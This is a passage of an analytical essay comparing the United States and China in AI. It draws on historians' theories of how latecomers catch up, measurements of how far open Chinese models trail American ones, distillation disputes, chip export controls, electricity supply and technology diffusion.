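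Morris, by contrast, expected other institutions to weaken the state. In 2010 he argued that problems such as climate change are too big for individual countries, while charities, businesses and local bodies often handle small problems better. He gave the European Union as an example of countries sharing powers in ways that would once have been hard to imagine. But he too thinks that place matters for the present. After Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016, he said the British should have been arguing about how to respond to China, because geography now favours China as the dominant power.

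The two historians partly mean different things by geography. Morris usually means location, such as the distance from Europe to America or the rivers of Mesopotamia, while Pomeranz means which societies are already rich and powerful. A video call between California and London shows that distance matters less than it did, but not that borders or wealth do. Morris would be right about both senses of geography only if machines, or a disaster, took control away from states altogether. As long as governments and companies decide who can use AI, Pomeranz has the stronger case.

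Location may also matter more for AI than Morris expected. In an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argue that other countries are coming to depend on the United States and China for models, chips and computing infrastructure. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and strong manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips. Both still need TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan, which makes the island a possible cause of war. In Morris's terms, AI has so far changed what geography means, much as ocean-going ships did. It has made power stations and chip factories more valuable.

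## China as the latecomer in AI, 2023–2026

In AI, the United States corresponds to Morris's core, and China to a periphery that can copy from it. Morris is not known to have extended his argument to this case, so using his two mechanisms to ask whether China will overtake the United States is an inference from his work.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also divide the world into a centre and a periphery, but in Huxiu's version of their essay, the United States and China are both at the centre. The periphery is everyone else, including the Kenyans and Filipinos who label training data for a few dollars an hour. Unlike Morris, they think challengers seldom bring an empire down, and that the cost of holding it together more often does.

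A country can lead in AI by building the most capable models, by using AI most widely across its economy, or by controlling the chips and electricity that models need. American companies lead in models and chips, China has far more electricity than the United States, and it is hard to say which country uses AI more widely.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most published measurements compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This works as a rough comparison of China with the United States, because the best open models are now Chinese and the best closed models are American.

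China first overtook the other followers, the companies whose open models trailed OpenAI's. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, the early open contenders were Llama, from the American company Meta, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. Open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, until July 2024. That December, V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 94.1 on four benchmarks, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

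In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the delay on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its online collection, *Open-weight models*, also covers hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

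| Measurement | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
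| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The three-month figures probably understate China's lag. Developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests whose questions are public, and the lag nearly doubles on tests whose questions are private. The comparisons also leave out stronger models that American labs have not released, so China is further behind the best American models than they suggest.

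Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looked closer still at its release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two other American models scored 53. But a comparison on release day favours the newcomer, because its rivals haven't had time to respond.

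China's delay behind the leader shows no clear trend. It grew slightly on Epoch's index, while AISI found that the delay in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The Nelson–Phelps model predicts that a follower that only copies will settle a few months behind a moving leader. But a follower that innovated as fast as the leader would also stay a few months behind, so the delay alone can't show how much of China's progress is copying.

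### How much of the progress is copying?

The most direct form of copying is distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger AI model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

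Alibaba researchers used OpenAI models to write training material, then scored and refined the answers before using them. A model trained only on its teacher's best answers can do better than the teacher's average, so this is a small example of copying and improving.

American officials object to the scale of distillation and to how companies get the answers. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. In September, several US agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article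 in the state-run *Global Times*, that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. The ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score makes the American view hard to accept in full. Kimi outscored most of the American models it might have been distilled from, though Opus 5.5 still scored higher. Since distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, Kimi's developers probably made substantial improvements of their own.

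The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Similarly, in the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower that only adopts existing technology depends on the leader's advances for its long-run technological growth.

Copying now also goes from China to the West. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes Western labs using Chinese models as teachers to train their own. The leader can therefore also use any improvement that Chinese developers publish.

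### Did the chip controls help China?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a 2021 commission that Eric Schmidt chaired, which called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

DeepSeek's V3 illustrates the substitution Gerschenkron described. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls and which exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the unrestricted version. The engineers therefore limited the traffic between machines and scheduled it to overlap with calculation. They also designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. It released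 R1 in January 2025. The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025) argues that R1 showed the best AI did not have to come from large American companies.

Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. DeepSeek's work shows how they could have spurred it. But the company published its methods, so American labs could use them on far more chips. A more efficient method gives a follower a lasting advantage only if the leader can't or won't adopt it.

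A rough calculation shows how far behind a shortage of chips should leave China. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%. Suppose that a lab's capability depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, that both countries have equally good methods, and that this product grows G-fold each year. Chinese labs would then trail by

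ln(70/10) / ln G years.

To illustrate, the delay is about ten months if G is 10, seven months if G is 30 and 21 months if G is 3. Unless growth is very fast, the measured delays in general ability are shorter than the formula gives, so Chinese firms seem to make up for part of the compute shortage through distillation or more efficient methods. For example, DW reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests with far less computing power. The delays may also be shorter because American firms use so much of their compute to serve customers, which would make the ratio for training smaller than seven to one.

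Domestic chips, above all Huawei's, could also replace the missing imports, but they probably haven't yet, since Chinese firms control only about a tenth of the world's compute. In the longer run the controls might still help Huawei by protecting it from foreign competition in China. Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026.

### China's electricity and America's chips

Morris's other mechanism is changed geography, and Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt give a reason AI might bring such a change. For decades companies could copy software almost for free, so natural resources hardly mattered to the industry. Frontier AI needs large amounts of energy, minerals, chips and capital. In Huxiu's rendering, countries below some minimum level of these cannot compete at all.

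China has a large advantage in electricity. Its National Energy Administration reported consumption of 9.85 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2024, up 6.8% from the year before. The United States consumed about 4.1 trillion, according to the US Energy Information Administration. US energy production grew only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2021, according to *Dan Wang's 2025 annual letter* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of a letter by the China analyst Dan Wang.

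It is less clear how much these totals matter. Brookings suggests that training one widely used frontier model could soon take as much electricity as 5 million American households use in a year. At about 10,500 kilowatt-hours per household, that is roughly 1.3% of American electricity consumption and 0.5% of China's. China's consumption grew by about twelve times that amount in 2024 alone, but the United States could also supply several such models. The harder problem for American companies is getting enough power to one site quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition as tightening limits, although American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

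Electricity is of little use for AI without chips, just as Mesopotamia's rivers were of little use for farming before irrigation. Cheap power makes it easier to run weaker chips, which need more electricity for the same work, but China still has to make or buy enough of them. The hill farmers could not move a river, but over time Americans can build more power stations and China can learn to make better chips. The advantage may therefore go to whichever country ends its own shortage first.

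China can also make this harder for the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points to China's hold over the raw materials, magnets and batteries that manufacturers need for robots and self-driving vehicles. But it also notes that China depends on foreign markets.

The chip industry also fits badly into Morris's division of the world. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them, and Japan supplies chipmaking machines and materials. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all belong to Morris's East, but they are American partners. The East could therefore become even more important to AI while helping the United States stay ahead of China.

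### What could keep the United States ahead?

Analysts disagree about whether rivals will quickly copy each breakthrough or find catching up slower and costlier, according to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reprinted *Foreign Affairs* essay. If catching up becomes harder, the reason will probably be money, users or AI's own contribution to research.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt illustrate the importance of money with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It was so much better than earlier ships that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to compete from a nearly equal start. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, despite the new cost of old-age pensions. They use the example to show how a leader can lose its advantage, but Britain still had more such battleships than Germany when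 war began. A new way of building AI might likewise erase an American lead, which American money might then restore.

Carnegie expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP. China relies more on state banks and government direction, and in this respect it resembles Gerschenkron's Russia. In 2017 it set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

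Ferguson argues separately, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), that the only real constraints on the race are financial and physical. The joint essay expresses doubt that a great power can afford technological leadership, military commitments abroad and generous welfare at once. In 2024 the US government spent about $881 billion on interest, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. But companies pay for most American AI, so public debt limits AI spending only indirectly. A fall in investors' confidence would threaten that spending more immediately.

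Customers can also help a leader stay ahead. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed labs could train their models directly on user feedback, which developers of open models would struggle to match. Lambert also thinks that further investment depends on real revenue, and that the story that China will certainly catch up is too simple. Another Interconnects article describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

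A lead in AI could grow by itself, because as models do more of the work of improving models, the lab with the best model may also improve fastest. Suppose that the leader's capability doubles in twelve months, that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and that a follower stays on the same path three months behind. The leader is 1.2 times as capable as the follower after its first doubling and 4.8 times as capable after its fifth.

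The lead would grow more slowly if research still depended on experiments that need scarce chips, though that dependence would also favour the country with more chips. Chinese labs could use American models, or models distilled from them, to speed up their own research. American labs can limit this by keeping their strongest models to themselves, but they would give up the revenue from those models.

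### Does the best model matter most?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a rival account of how countries overtake each other. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity only once many industries have adopted them, which can take decades. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains most, even if another country invented it or dominates the new industry.

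Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain because it trained many mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another, even though Germany was ahead in advanced fields such as chemicals. Japan is an even more useful comparison for China. It copied and improved as well as any latecomer in Morris's history, and by the 1980s it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many Americans expected it to become the world's leading economy. Ding argues that it fell short because the United States spread computing more widely.

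Ding has also argued that China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it. Chinese policy now seems aimed at correcting this. Rhodium Group describes a strategy of deploying cheap, near-frontier models, partly because export controls make it hard to compete at the frontier. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation because smaller models are easier to use in factories. The Council on Foreign Relations sees China concentrating on AI in the physical economy, where it has roughly 2 million industrial robots.

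Lower prices should help Chinese models spread. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, a 1 to 2% difference in knowledge isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. The saving is not always that large. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

The available numbers do not show that China is ahead in use. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without any AI, so the number of robots is a poor measure of AI use. A more relevant figure from Sequoia is that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. But this measures how widely developers around the world use a Chinese product, not how widely Chinese businesses use AI. Sequoia adds that most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese open models somewhere in their products.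 If Ding is right, much of the benefit goes to the economy that uses the models, so China may be helping the United States to spread AI.
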